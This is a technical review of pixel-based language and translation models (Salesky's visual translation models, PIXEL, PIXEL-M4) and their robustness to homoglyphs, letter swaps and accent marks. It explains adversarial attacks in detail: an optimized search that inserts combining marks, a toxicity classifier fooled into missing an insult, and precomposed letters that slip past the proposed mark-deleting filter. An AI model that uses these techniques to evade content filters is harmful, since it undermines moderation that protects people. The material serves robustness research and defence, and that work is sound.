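| Visual, stride 5 | 130.5 | 3.9× | 35.1 |

Reducing the stride from 10 to 5 nearly doubled the training time and raised the score by 0.3 BLEU. Salesky and colleagues write that their best models train faster than character-level models, which take 2.3 times as long to train as BPE models. This is true at a stride of 10, but not for the German model with the headline score.

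The model is at most 1% larger, and rendering a sentence takes a fraction of a second. In a later talk, *Translation and Language Modeling with Pixels*, Salesky (2024) reported that training took about 1.4 times as long as for a subword model, with no significant difference in speed once a model is in use. Storing the rendered images takes about 400 times the disk space of the text, so it is better to render them as needed.

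### Altered text at full strength

For the robustness tests, a script altered each source word with probability p, wherever the alteration could apply. Neither model had been trained on altered text. The BLEU scores below are for p = 1, where every eligible word was altered.

| Alteration | Language | BPE, clean | BPE, altered | Visual, clean | Visual, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin look-alikes | Russian | 25.4 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 22.0 |
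| Vowel marks | Arabic | 32.1 | 1.7 | 31.6 | 25.2 |
| Numbers for letters | French | 36.7 | 0.3 | 36.2 | 0.7 |
| Numbers for letters | German | 33.6 | 0.7 | 35.1 | 1.2 |
| Two neighboring letters swapped | German | 33.6 | 1.9 | 35.1 | 25.9 |
| Two neighboring letters swapped | Arabic | 32.1 | 2.3 | 31.6 | 9.3 |
| Inner letters shuffled | German | 33.6 | 6.5 | 35.1 | 16.9 |

In Russian, the visual model kept 88% of its score and the BPE model kept 6%. One test sentence means "I'm going to tell you about that technology". At p = 0.8, the visual model translated it correctly except for writing "this" instead of "that", while the BPE model produced "I'm going to put my mouth in the dam of ecsta chhallogi". Using single characters as tokens did not help, since a character-level model scored 0.2 at p = 0.5.

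The paper describes the visual model's loss on look-alikes as almost nothing, but the model lost three points out of 25. Exact homoglyphs produce the same image, so the whole loss must come from replacements that change the image. In two examples from Salesky's slides, the script replaced Я with R, roughly its mirror image, and a small м with a capital M. The Russian test therefore mixes exact homoglyphs with fairly crude ones, and the visual model handled most of the crude ones too.

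The Arabic marks are a harder test because each one changes the image. The paper's text reports that the visual model loses at most 4 BLEU, but its full-strength results show a loss of 6.4, a fifth of the clean score. The visual model still did far better than the BPE model, which translated a sentence about being the youngest of seven children as "We grew up as a teacher, and we gave me a hug". In her 2024 talk, Salesky compared each model's vectors for the same words with and without the marks. The average cosine similarity was 0.73 for the visual model and 0.41 for the subword model.

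These marks were the normal Arabic vowel signs in their normal places. In 2023, Boucher and colleagues searched for the most harmful accent marks, and adding up to five per sentence cut the German visual model's chrF from 57.9 to 24.5.

When numbers replaced letters, both models collapsed at high substitution rates, but the visual model led by more than 5 BLEU when up to 30% of words were altered. In one French sentence, "ans" (years) became "an5" and "une" (a) became "un3". The BPE model gave the person's age as 75 instead of 70 and wrote "a third hip" instead of "a new hip", while the visual model got both details right. At these lower rates, most of the windows are still normal, so the model can often infer an altered word from the rest of the sentence. When substitution is at its highest, that context disappears, and the characters' shapes offer little help.

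The visual model's robustness extends beyond lookalike characters to swapped letters. A swap leaves the same letters in nearly the same place, so many of the windows still look similar. With every word altered, the BPE tokenizer needed 2.25 times as many pieces for the German text. The visual model did much worse on Arabic swaps, probably because joined letters change shape when their neighbors change.

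### What the images contribute

The system differs from a BPE model in using both images and overlapping windows, and either could explain the results. To separate the two effects, Salesky and colleagues trained a model on overlapping groups of three characters, so "This is" becomes "thi", "his", "is " and so on. Each group held about as much text as a window and had its own learned vector, with no image involved. The table compares this model with the others on clean text and on text with letters swapped at p = 0.5.

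| | Visual, clean | Groups, clean | BPE, clean | Visual, swapped | Groups, swapped | BPE, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.1 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| French | 36.2 | 36.4 | 36.7 | 28.4 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| Russian | 25.0 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 31.6 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Korean | 16.6 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 10.8 |

Overlap alone explains most of the German lead on clean text but none of the robustness. When letters were out of order, the groups did worse than BPE in every language. They also failed on clean Korean, Japanese and Chinese, where there are so many possible groups that most are too rare to get a well-trained vector.

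This control removes the images, but it also brings back a fixed table in which "thi" and "thj" have unrelated vectors. A model that built its vectors from single letters might handle swaps without using images, so the swap results may come more from building vectors out of parts than from vision. This explanation doesn't extend to homoglyphs, because character codes carry no information about shape. The character-level model's result of 0.2 on Russian look-alikes is consistent with this limitation.

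BPE-dropout makes a text model more robust without the added computation of rendering text as images. It randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges during training, so the model might see "hello" split as "hell" and "o" or as "h" and "ello", and it learns to handle fragments. On clean text, BPE-dropout beat the visual model in all seven languages, by 0.7 to 1.9 BLEU, which weakens the paper's claim to have matched text models. It also stayed ahead on Russian look-alikes and Arabic marks at p = 0.1. At higher rates its scores kept falling, while the visual model's fell little or not at all. For a translator that expects damage to fewer than one word in ten, BPE-dropout looks like the better choice.

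Salesky and colleagues also ran Google Docs' spellchecker over the fully altered test sentences and then translated the corrected text with both models.

| Alteration | BPE | BPE, spellchecked | Visual | Visual, spellchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian look-alikes | 1.6 | 2.1 | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Arabic vowel marks | 1.7 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| French swaps | 2.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 | 29.1 |
| German swaps | 1.9 | 1.9 | 25.9 | 14.1 |

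The spellchecker greatly improved the BPE model's results on French swaps, raising them above those of the visual model without a spellchecker. It barely helped with look-alikes or vowel marks, and it badly damaged the visual model's German input, presumably by replacing garbled words with the wrong real ones.

However, a spellchecker is a weak baseline for this purpose. A lookup table could probably undo most of the Russian replacements, since the script drew them from a fixed list, and a program can simply delete Arabic vowel marks. Salesky and colleagues tested neither repair. Their results show that a visual model can do without such rules, which matters when the noise can't be predicted, but not that it beats a good rule on the noise the rule was written for.

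All these robustness results also come from the small TED models. The paper has no noise tests for the models trained on millions of sentences, although, according to its introduction, more training data alone often makes text models more robust.

### Text that is noisy by accident

Salesky and colleagues also tested the TED models on text without deliberate alterations, using Reddit comments in French, German and Japanese, and Russian patent abstracts.

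| Test set | BPE | Single characters | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Reddit | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| German Reddit | 18.2 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Japanese Reddit | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Russian patents | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

The patents are the closest of these to a homoglyph attack, because faulty OCR had left look-alikes from the wrong alphabet in them. 3% of the source characters fell outside the Cyrillic range, though some of those were correct, as in chemical formulas. The visual model gained 0.6 BLEU over BPE, compared with more than 20 in the full-strength test. In French it gained nothing, and in German the character-level model did slightly better.

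All the models had learned from talks, which are very different from comments and patents. Unfamiliar words and subjects probably caused many of the errors, which would hide part of any benefit. Still, these results suggest that visual input helps little with ordinary noise because the noise is too sparse, and that its large gains depend on heavy alteration, which is usually deliberate.

### One model for many languages, 2023

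The 2021 system needed a separate model, with its own window and stride, for each source language. *Multilingual Pixel Representations for Translation and Effective Cross-lingual Transfer* (Salesky, Verma and colleagues, 2023) introduced models that each translate many languages into English, with a window of 24 pixels and a stride of 12 for every language. It also switched to a renderer that can use another font for a missing character, so a stray foreign letter no longer has to appear as an empty box.

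| Training data | BPE | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| 7 languages, 1.2 million sentence pairs | 25.7 | 26.2 |
| 59 languages, 5.1 million sentence pairs | 23.8 | 28.4 |

The small loss on clean text had become a gain, which was large with 59 languages. Model size explains little of this gain. With 59 languages, the visual model had 87 million parameters and the BPE model had 82 million. With seven languages, the difference in size was larger, 87 million against 55 million, but enlarging the BPE model made it worse.

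The 2021 architecture was unstable with several languages at once. With seven languages, moving three of the six decoder layers to the encoder raised the visual model's score from 18.5 to 21.3 at the same total size. Removing the subword table takes away about a third of a multilingual model's parameters, and the visual model seems to need them back in the encoder. Removing the overlap between windows lowered performance by about 10%.

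The gain comes mainly from sharing the visual embedder across languages. An average training step updated only about 3% of the subword model's token vectors, whereas every step updated the whole visual embedder, so anything it learned about Cyrillic shapes from Russian also helped with Belarusian. Belarusian had only 4,509 training sentences, but the data included more than 600,000 in Cyrillic script, and the Belarusian score rose from 19.2 to 28.5. Across the 59 languages, the size of the improvement correlated strongly (0.70) with the amount of data in a language's script but showed no clear relation to the amount in the language itself. Bengali and Tamil, whose scripts had only about 5,000 sentences each, were the only languages whose scores fell.

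The same sharing also helped with new scripts. Salesky and colleagues further trained the seven-language models, whose original training data contained almost no Hebrew letters, on Hebrew. The visual model scored about 30% higher than a BPE model with new Hebrew tokens added to its vocabulary, averaged over training sets of 10,000 to 150,000 sentences.

In her 2024 talk, Salesky reported that the visual model only matched the subword model in a much larger experiment, with 11 Indian languages and 50 million training sentences. The visual model's advantage may shrink when every script has plenty of data.

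The 2023 work shows that visual input need not reduce accuracy, but it includes no test on altered text, so it doesn't show whether a multilingual model is as robust as the 2021 models. According to its ethics statement, pixel-based filters could make look-alike characters less effective for getting past both hate-speech filters and censors.

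## PIXEL, a language model trained on images of text, 2022

Each of the 2021 translation models could do only one job. Most language software instead starts from a general model that has already learned from a large body of text (pretraining). Developers then train it further on labelled examples of their own task (fine-tuning). BERT, which Google released in 2018, became the usual starting point for classification and tagging. It learns by filling in hidden tokens.

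*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, a language model that fills in hidden parts of an image of text. Salesky was a co-author, and the model's rendered input follows that of the 2021 translation system.

### Filling in hidden patches

The renderer draws a text as one strip, 16 pixels high and up to 8,464 pixels wide. PIXEL cuts the strip into at most 529 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each wide enough for about two characters. Unlike the windows used in 2021, the patches don't overlap, which keeps the input short. A full strip of 529 patches needs about as much memory as BERT's longest input. A black patch marks the end of a text or separates two texts, and the model ignores the blank patches after the end.

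A patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three color values each, or 768 numbers. A learned matrix E turns these numbers into a vector, and a fixed vector p records the patch's place in the strip:

eᵢ = xᵢE + pᵢ

Here xᵢ is the list of pixel values in patch i. This single matrix replaces BERT's embedding table. *Insights from Pixel Language Modeling* (Elliott, 2025) displayed the matrix as 768 small image filters. Many respond to horizontal strokes and only a few to curves, probably because patch borders cut through so many letters.

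During pretraining, the program hides a quarter of the patches, in runs of one to six, averaging 3.1. A single hidden patch often contains only parts of letters, which a model could complete from the neighboring strokes without learning much about words. Longer runs hide whole words, and in early versions they worked slightly better than scattered patches.

The encoder, a Transformer with 12 layers, processes only the visible patches, about 396 in a full strip. An eight-layer decoder receives the encoder's output, with a placeholder vector in each gap, and predicts the 768 pixel values of every hidden patch. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions:

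L = (1/|Q|) Σ ‖(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ − oᵢ‖²

The sum runs over Q, the set of hidden patches that contain text. The decoder's prediction is oᵢ, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the true patch's pixels.

When the model is unsure of a pixel's value, an intermediate guess minimizes the expected squared error. Suppose a hidden pixel is black (1) in half of the plausible texts and white (0) in the other half. A guess of 1 or 0 has an expected squared error of 0.5, while a guess of 0.5 has one of 0.25. PIXEL therefore fills long gaps with blurred text in which several candidate words overlap.

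This training doesn't use character codes, because the input and the target are both images, so the same-image argument applies to PIXEL. PIXEL can't write text, because its decoder produces pixels rather than characters. MIXAR, a successor from 2026, also generates text.

Rust and colleagues pretrained PIXEL on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, which total about 3.1 billion words and closely match BERT's training data. Pretraining took about 16 passes over this text and lasted eight days on eight Nvidia A100 processors. The encoder has 86 million parameters and the decoder 26 million.

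To adapt PIXEL to a particular task, developers replace the decoder with a small classifier. The resulting model is smaller than BERT, which has 110 million parameters. For tasks that label individual words, the renderer starts each word at a new patch, and the classifier predicts the word's label from that patch.

### Accuracy on clean text

PIXEL did worse than BERT on English. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over five runs. GLUE is a set of nine tests of sentence understanding, and the next three rows show scores for three of them.

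| English task | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 80.0 | 74.1 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 60.3 | 38.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.2 | 96.7 |

The loss is small in tagging and large in tasks that depend on the meaning or structure of a whole sentence. Rust and colleagues suggest longer pretraining as one remedy. The visual translation models of 2021 scored within about a point of their text counterparts, so a defender gives up more performance with PIXEL.

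The ranking reverses for scripts that BERT's vocabulary lacks. BERT's tokenizer replaces any word it can't build from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so all such words look the same to the model. Rust and colleagues fine-tuned both models to tag other languages and counted these tokens.

| Language | Unknown tokens in BERT's input | BERT tagging accuracy | PIXEL tagging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
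| Arabic | 1.8% | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Hindi | 32.6% | 86.4 | 96.3 |
| Chinese | 73.2% | 58.6 | 92.8 |
| Korean | 84.7% | 60.0 | 94.2 |
| Coptic | 93.6% | 26.5 | 96.0 |

Only about 0.05% of PIXEL's pretraining text was in languages other than English, so it learned to tag Coptic almost entirely from the fine-tuning examples. Across the languages, PIXEL's lead over BERT correlated strongly (0.9) with the share of tokens unknown to BERT.

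A broader vocabulary also solves much of this problem. On a large set of Korean questions, PIXEL scored 78.0 and the English BERT 14.9, but a BERT pretrained on 104 languages scored 90.0. *Pixology* (Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues) notes that PIXEL performs worse than BERT in most contexts apart from new scripts and altered spelling.

### The confusables test

To test the models on altered spelling, Rust and colleagues used Zeroé, a 2020 benchmark by Eger and Benz whose attacks shuffle letters, drop vowels, imitate typing errors and make other small changes. They replaced its visual attack with substitutions from the Unicode confusables table. They compared PIXEL and BERT at three levels of noise on English tagging and on SNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

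Most of the alterations had little effect on tagging in either model. But with look-alike characters, BERT's accuracy fell to 38%, while PIXEL's stayed above 92%.

Both models lost accuracy on SNLI as the noise increased, but PIXEL lost less than BERT for most types of alteration, though the size of the effect varied by type. These comparisons use a single run of each model, so chance could affect the smaller differences on SNLI, though it could hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points in tagging. The share of letters that changed is also unclear, because the paper calls the noise "token-level" in one place and gives the rate as character substitutions in another.

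Rust and colleagues altered the fine-tuning text as well as the test text, so both models had already trained on look-alike characters. The 2021 translation models had trained only on clean text.

This makes BERT's collapse harder to explain. Eger and colleagues had found that training on altered text raised a tagger's accuracy by 12 points, and BERT should have gained a similar amount. A likely reason it didn't is that the tokenizer replaces a whole word with the unknown token if it contains a look-alike missing from BERT's vocabulary, and training cannot recover the word. BERT's 38% is not far above its score on Coptic, where the same thing happened to nearly every word.

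If so, the test partly measures a weakness of one old tokenizer. A byte-level tokenizer never discards a character, so a model that uses one could learn from altered training text that the bytes D0 B0 often stand for the letter a. Rust and colleagues compared PIXEL only with BERT on this test, so it is unclear how much of the 54-point gap comes from reading text as images.

PIXEL's result is also ambiguous. Exact homoglyphs produce the same patches as the ordinary letters, so PIXEL needs no training to handle them. Imperfect ones change the patches, but the replacements for training and testing came from the same table, so PIXEL may have memorized each altered shape. A test on look-alikes absent from the fine-tuning text would show whether PIXEL had memorized shapes or learned to recognize resemblance in general. Liu, Jiang and Wu tested their classifier this way in 2020, and its accuracy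 still fell by up to 15%.

In another experiment, Rust and colleagues fine-tuned and tested PIXEL with a font that replaces each letter with a small icon of an object or animal. Tagging accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 96.7% in the original font. The icons look nothing like letters, so PIXEL must have learned the new alphabet during fine-tuning. The confusables test is harder in one respect, because a letter can have many substitutes instead of one fixed icon. Still, a score above 92% after fine-tuning on the substitutes does not prove that PIXEL relied on their resemblance to ordinary letters.

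Rust and colleagues write that PIXEL's robustness depends on fine-tuning, and that without it the model can struggle when text looks different from the pretraining text. The Russian translation test of 2021 is therefore better evidence about look-alikes that a model was not trained on, although its training sets were much smaller. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) later fine-tuned PIXEL on clean text only and found that typing errors reduced its accuracy less than BERT's, but they did not test homoglyphs.

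The paper also presents heatmaps that mark which parts of the image contributed most to a decision. They are about as clear with 80% substitution as with none, which Rust and colleagues take as further evidence of robustness. But all the examples come from correct predictions, so they can't show how PIXEL fails.

A lookup in the confusables table would probably have protected BERT in this test, since the attack took its substitutes from the same table. PIXEL's potential advantage is with look-alikes outside the table, which this experiment did not include.

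### Fonts and drawing programs

The font and the drawing program are in effect part of the model, because they determine every pixel value it receives. PIXEL learned from text drawn in one Noto font by a program called PyGame. Rust and colleagues later switched to PangoCairo, a program that is faster and handles complex scripts better. They adjusted the font size to match, but the two programs still shape letters slightly differently.

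Rust and colleagues say that fine-tuning easily overcomes this mismatch, but they recommend PyGame for any use of PIXEL without fine-tuning. They went back to PyGame for seven of the nine tasks in their GLUE experiments and report that it made training more stable on some of them, even though few readers would notice the difference in the rendered text.

The font comparison shows the effect of larger changes. In each case the researchers fine-tuned and tested PIXEL in the same font.

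| Font | Tagging | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original Noto font | 96.7 | 89.6 |
| Noto font with serifs | 95.9 | 84.2 |
| Icons | 93.9 | 72.9 |

Adding serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, lowered PIXEL's sentiment analysis score by more than five points. PIXEL had learned from only one typeface, and Rust and colleagues expect that pretraining on varied fonts would help. Until a model is trained that way, a defender should keep the font fixed. This is easy when the input arrives as encoded text, because the defender renders it and the attacker controls only the characters.

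Changing the font hurts PIXEL's performance much less on tagging than on sentiment analysis, so its tagging result with confusable characters may overstate how well it would defend spam or toxicity filters, which classify whole texts.

No single font can cover all of Unicode, because a font file can hold at most 65,535 glyphs. PangoCairo fills most of the gaps with glyphs from fallback fonts. These may differ slightly in width or thickness from the letters they imitate, but the model still receives images that resemble those letters.

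Rendering adds little delay. On a desktop computer, PangoCairo rendered 3,944 lines of English Wikipedia per second. BERT's fast tokenizer processed 4,783 lines per second one at a time and 19,129 in batches, which the renderer did not yet support. On Chinese text, the renderer was slightly faster than the unbatched tokenizer, at 6,309 lines per second against 5,684. PIXEL's inputs were only a little longer than BERT's in English, and shorter in Finnish and Turkish. Running PIXEL therefore takes about as much computation as running BERT. By contrast, the best German translation model of 2021 needed four times as many windows as BPE tokens.

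### Two characters to a patch, 2023

PIXEL cuts the strip of rendered text every 16 pixels, regardless of where words begin, so a word that starts five pixels into a patch produces different patches from the same word at the start of one. In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023), Lotz, Salesky and colleagues found that the most frequent patches in PIXEL's training data were mostly slightly shifted images of "the". The model has to learn separately that these patches all mean the same thing, and many other patches appear only once in training.

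They compared this continuous rendering with three more regular layouts:

- **Words** starts each word at a new patch.
- **Mono** uses a font in which every character has the same width.
- **Bigrams** draws exactly two characters in each patch and pads the end of a word with blank space, so a word always produces the same patches. "Growing" becomes "gr", "ow", "in" and "g".

Lotz and colleagues pretrained a small model of 22 million parameters with each layout. Parsing here means working out which words in a sentence depend on which others. The parsing scores are averages over several languages.

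| Rendering | Parsing | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 76.2 | 71.0 |
| Words | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| Mono | 75.9 | 74.4 |
| Bigrams | 76.1 | 75.4 |

The small bigram model beat the original PIXEL on GLUE (75.4 against 74.1) with about a quarter of the parameters. At PIXEL's full size, a bigram model scored 78.0, two points behind BERT. About two thirds of PIXEL's deficit on English sentences therefore came from where the program cut the image. Elliott, who worked on both papers, considers the layout one of the main lessons of this research and compares it to tokenization.

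A model performs worse when the text layout changes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Lotz and colleagues pretrained a small model on continuously rendered text and fine-tuned it on text rendered as bigrams, and it scored only 61.1 on GLUE. Pretraining on bigrams and fine-tuning on continuous text lowered the score to 53.0, although the letters and font were the same throughout. This fits the earlier warning about drawing programs and shows that fine-tuning can't fully correct for a change in layout.

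Lotz and colleagues compared the layouts on ordinary text, so the layouts' effect on homoglyph attacks is uncertain. In continuous rendering, a look-alike wider than the original letter pushes all the following text to the right and changes every later patch. Bigrams should limit this damage because each word starts at a fresh patch, so later words look the same as before. An extra visible character would change the later pairs in its own word but not in others.

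On the other hand, bigrams make the input more like a fixed vocabulary. Common pairs such as "th" always produce the same patch, which appears often in training. An imperfect homoglyph then produces a patch that was rare or absent in training. Lotz and colleagues found that a word's frequency in training affected its vector, as it does in BERT. On a test of sentence similarity, changing all the text to lower case improved results from the bigram model's middle layers about as much as switching from continuous rendering to bigrams had. Upper-case and lower-case letters mean the same in most sentences, yet the less frequent shapes gave worse results, and the same could happen with accented letters.

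Bigram and mono layouts may also misplace accents near a patch border, and Lotz and colleagues warn that a renderer may need a smaller font to fit two accented characters into one patch.

### Four scripts in one model, 2025

In *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025), Kesen, Lotz and colleagues kept the bigram layout and PIXEL's architecture but pretrained on equal amounts of English, Hindi, Ukrainian and simplified Chinese web text. Their model, PIXEL-M4, processed about 135 billion patches, the same number as the English-only version. The table gives scores for sorting sentences by topic. The BERT column uses a separate model for each script, except for Korean and Greek, which use the English BERT.

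| Language | English-only bigram model | PIXEL-M4 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.3 | 83.9 | 88.1 |
| Ukrainian | 44.4 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 74.7 | 83.8 |
| Chinese | 48.5 | 75.5 | 89.5 |
| Korean | 37.8 | 64.7 | 15.4 |
| Greek | 34.3 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
| Average of 23 languages | 46.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 |

Russian improved by 37 points although it was not a pretraining language, presumably because it shares most of its letters with Ukrainian. English topic scores barely changed, but English parsing fell from 89.6 to 87.6. In topic classification, each BERT still scored higher than PIXEL-M4 in the language it was pretrained on, but PIXEL-M4 beat the English BERT in German (67.3 against 63.8) and Finnish (60.6 against 43.5).

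The mixture of scripts matters for homoglyphs because English and Ukrainian share many letter shapes. PIXEL-M4's training data contained the same image of an a in both languages, so the model had to use the neighboring letters to distinguish them. It also learned shapes such as the Cyrillic к, which would have been very rare in the English-only model's training data. This might help it process an English word that contains a к, or might lead it to treat the word as Ukrainian. Kesen and colleagues tested topic classification, parsing and named entity recognition only on ordinary text, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

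## Accent marks used to attack models that read rendered text, 2023

The noise tests on PIXEL and on the 2021 translation models altered characters at random, without searching for a model's weak points. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) ran optimized attacks on ordinary text models and proposed rendering the input as an image as a defense. In 2023, *When Vision Fails*, by the same four researchers and Jenny Blessing, used accent marks to break both that defense and the German version of the visual translation model.

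### Reading the text back with OCR

The attacks in *Bad Characters* leave a text looking the same or nearly the same. Some use homoglyphs. Others insert invisible characters, add a letter followed by a backspace that removes it from view, or use control characters to display letters in a different order from how they are stored. When the researchers typed "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, Google Translate translated it into Russian as "папа" ("father").

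The defense renders the input as an image, uses an OCR engine to convert the image back into encoded text, and gives the model only this new text. This removes invisible characters, which don't appear in the image. A Cyrillic а normally comes back as a Latin a, since an OCR engine set up for English outputs English letters. Inputs that render to the same image give the model the same text and so produce the same output. A developer can add this step to an existing model without retraining it.

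The researchers tested this defense on Facebook's English-to-French translation model, using 500 sentences for each type of attack. They rendered the text in Unifont and converted it back with Tesseract, an OCR engine they had fine-tuned on that font. The defense stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or backspaces, and most homoglyph attacks. It also lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%, because Tesseract misread some ordinary sentences.

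The homoglyphs that got through must have looked different from the Latin letters in Unifont. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, which could not happen if the images were identical.

A more serious gap was that the test reused alterations found by searching against the undefended model, and no search targeted the model with the OCR step added. An attacker who knew about that step would look for text that the OCR engine misreads. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) had already shown that small changes to images of printed text could make an OCR system replace chosen words with their opposites. But those changes were to individual pixels, which someone who submits encoded text can't directly control, because the defender draws the image.

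### Drawing on the image with text

Combining marks let an attacker draw on the image in a limited way. Boucher and colleagues count 256 of them in Unicode. The attacker can put one after any letter, including letters that no language accents, and each mark adds a few dark pixels where the attacker chooses.

The attack program picks up to five accent marks and their positions in a sentence. It starts from random choices, runs the model on each marked version and measures how bad the output is. It then mixes these choices to make new ones, and replaces an old choice with a new one whenever the new one makes the output worse. After about 350 trials, it returns the most harmful version.

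This is a small search. The researchers used the 73 marks that their font, Arial Unicode, could draw. There are 3,650 ways to add one of these marks to a 50-character sentence and about five quadrillion ways to add five. *Bad Characters*, which used a search of the same size, describes its results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

The search needs the model's outputs but not its internal values, so it also works on commercial services. For translation, it compares the output with a correct translation. For classification, it uses the probability the model assigns to each label. Hiding these probabilities probably wouldn't help much. In a 2021 experiment on undefended text, attackers who tried to force a particular label succeeded 80.0% of the time with the probabilities and 79.6% of the time with only the final label.

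### The damage from five marks

Boucher and colleagues generated 500 attacked examples per system at each limit on accent marks, from zero to five. They used TrOCR, Microsoft's Transformer-based OCR model, for the OCR defense.

| System | Measure | No marks | Up to five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, then English-to-French translation | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| OCR, then toxicity classifier | Percent correct | 87.6 | 31.8 |
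| Visual German-to-English translation | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, answering questions | F1 (out of 100) | 67.6 | 5.0 |

A chrF score of 24 is worse than it sounds, because even an unrelated sentence in the right language shares some short character sequences with the reference and so scores above zero.

The toxicity classifier published by IBM fell below 50% accuracy with only two accent marks. The attack hid the insult in "Your house is ugly, too" and also made the classifier flag the harmless "Pic of the day Wednesday" as toxic.

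A separate test of TrOCR suggests that the errors start in the OCR step. Its output was almost perfect on short English sentences without marks, but with five marks it was on average 12 single-character edits away from the correct text. An OCR model that ignored or copied all five marks would be at most five edits away, so TrOCR must also have misread letters, and the translation model or classifier then received the wrong words.

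Google's CANINE computes a vector for each character from its code point, without using images or a subword tokenizer. Its developers hoped this would make it more flexible with unfamiliar characters, but it lost 93% of its score. That does not necessarily make it the weakest of the four systems, because the tasks differ. F1 here measures the words an answer shares with the correct one, so a question-answering model that picks the wrong phrase can score zero, while a bad translation still earns partial credit.

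The researchers don't report testing the same marks on the translation model or the toxicity classifier without OCR, so their results show that the visual defenses fail under this attack, but not whether an undefended model would do better or worse. The marks would probably also make the undefended translation model less accurate, since they would break up its tokens.

The OCR defense may have created the IBM classifier's weakness to accent marks. Some tokenizers strip accents, as BERT's did for the toxicity classifier Detoxify. Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM classifier in the 2021 experiments, and *Bad Characters* suggests that its tokenizer probably discards them. If it also discards accents, the marks would have been harmless without OCR, which turned marked letters into wrong ones. However, homoglyphs, reordering and backspaces had lowered the undefended classifier's performance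 by up to 75%, and OCR should prevent much of that loss.

### The reader study

The marks are visible, so Boucher and colleagues checked whether people could still read the text. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded six identical low-quality responses. The remaining 194 participants retyped short marked sentences without the marks and judged whether each of 12 other marked sentences was toxic.

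Between 93.3% and 97.9% of participants retyped each sentence correctly. Most errors replaced a word with a similar one, such as "tube" for "tub". For the toxicity task, the researchers chose six sentences that the OCR-defended classifier got right and six that it got wrong. On the six it got wrong, between 93.8% and 99.0% of participants answered correctly. The participants' lowest score in this task, 80.4%, was on "this band sucks anyways", where they may have disagreed about what counts as toxic rather than misread the words.

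The study supports the claim that people can read English with a few stray accents. It didn't compare the marked sentences with unmarked ones, so some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with the marks. The sentences were all short, hand-picked and in English. No readers judged the marked German sentences that defeated the visual translation model. Accents matter more in German, where two dots turn "schon" (already) into "schön" (beautiful).

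### Average damage and worst-case damage

Vowel marks on every eligible word had cut the 2021 Arabic model's BLEU score by only a fifth. At most five marks per sentence cut the German model's chrF score by 58%. BLEU and chrF are not directly comparable, but the damage to the German model appears much greater, even though the attack used far fewer marks.

Much of the explanation probably lies in how each test chose its alterations. Let S be the score of a translation, f the model, r the renderer and x + a the sentence x with an alteration a. A test with random noise estimates the average score over alterations drawn by chance:

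average case = E[S(f(r(x + a)))]

An optimized attack searches the set A of permitted alterations for the lowest score:

worst case = min S(f(r(x + a))), over all a in A

The minimum is never higher than the average over the same set, and it can be much lower. Suppose that one placement of marks in 200 ruins a sentence. Random noise would ruin the sentence 0.5% of the time, and the model would look almost perfectly robust in a test. But an attacker who tried 350 random placements would have an 83% chance of finding a ruinous one. The actual search should do better, because it builds on placements that cause partial damage.

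The Arabic marks also differed in kind from the attack marks. Arabic writers normally leave out short-vowel signs, as *Improving Arabic Diacritization by Learning to Diacritize and Translate* (2021) explains, and readers supply them from context. Salesky and colleagues added correct signs, which agreed with the meaning of the sentence, but a wrong sign can change that meaning. *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020), a study of translated Arabic reviews, gives the example of a word that means "nicest" with a short a on its third letter and "envelopes" with a short u. An attacker could look for such pairs, which the 2021 test by Salesky and colleagues did not cover.

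A German translation model cannot ignore small marks, because it must distinguish "schon" ("already") from "schön" ("beautiful"). The attack program could add the two dots, so some of its successful attacks may have produced other real German words. If it changed "schon" to "schön", a model that answered "beautiful" would have lost points for correctly translating the word in the image.

Boucher and colleagues report no test with five marks placed at random, so it is unknown how much of the German drop came from the search and how much from the marks being unfamiliar.

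### Deleting the marks

The researchers' main remedy is to delete any of the 112 characters in Unicode's main block of combining marks (U+0300 to U+036F) before rendering. They write that this fully removes the threat, but they report no test of it.

They are almost certainly right about the attack as they ran it. All 73 marks fall inside the range, so deletion restores the original sentence exactly, unless it already contained combining marks. But an attacker who knows about the filter would use something else.

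The easiest substitute is a precomposed letter, such as the single-character form of é, U+00E9. It lies outside the filtered range, so the filter leaves its accent in place. Precomposed letters don't cover every combination of letter and mark, so the attacker has fewer options, but there are still hundreds to choose from.

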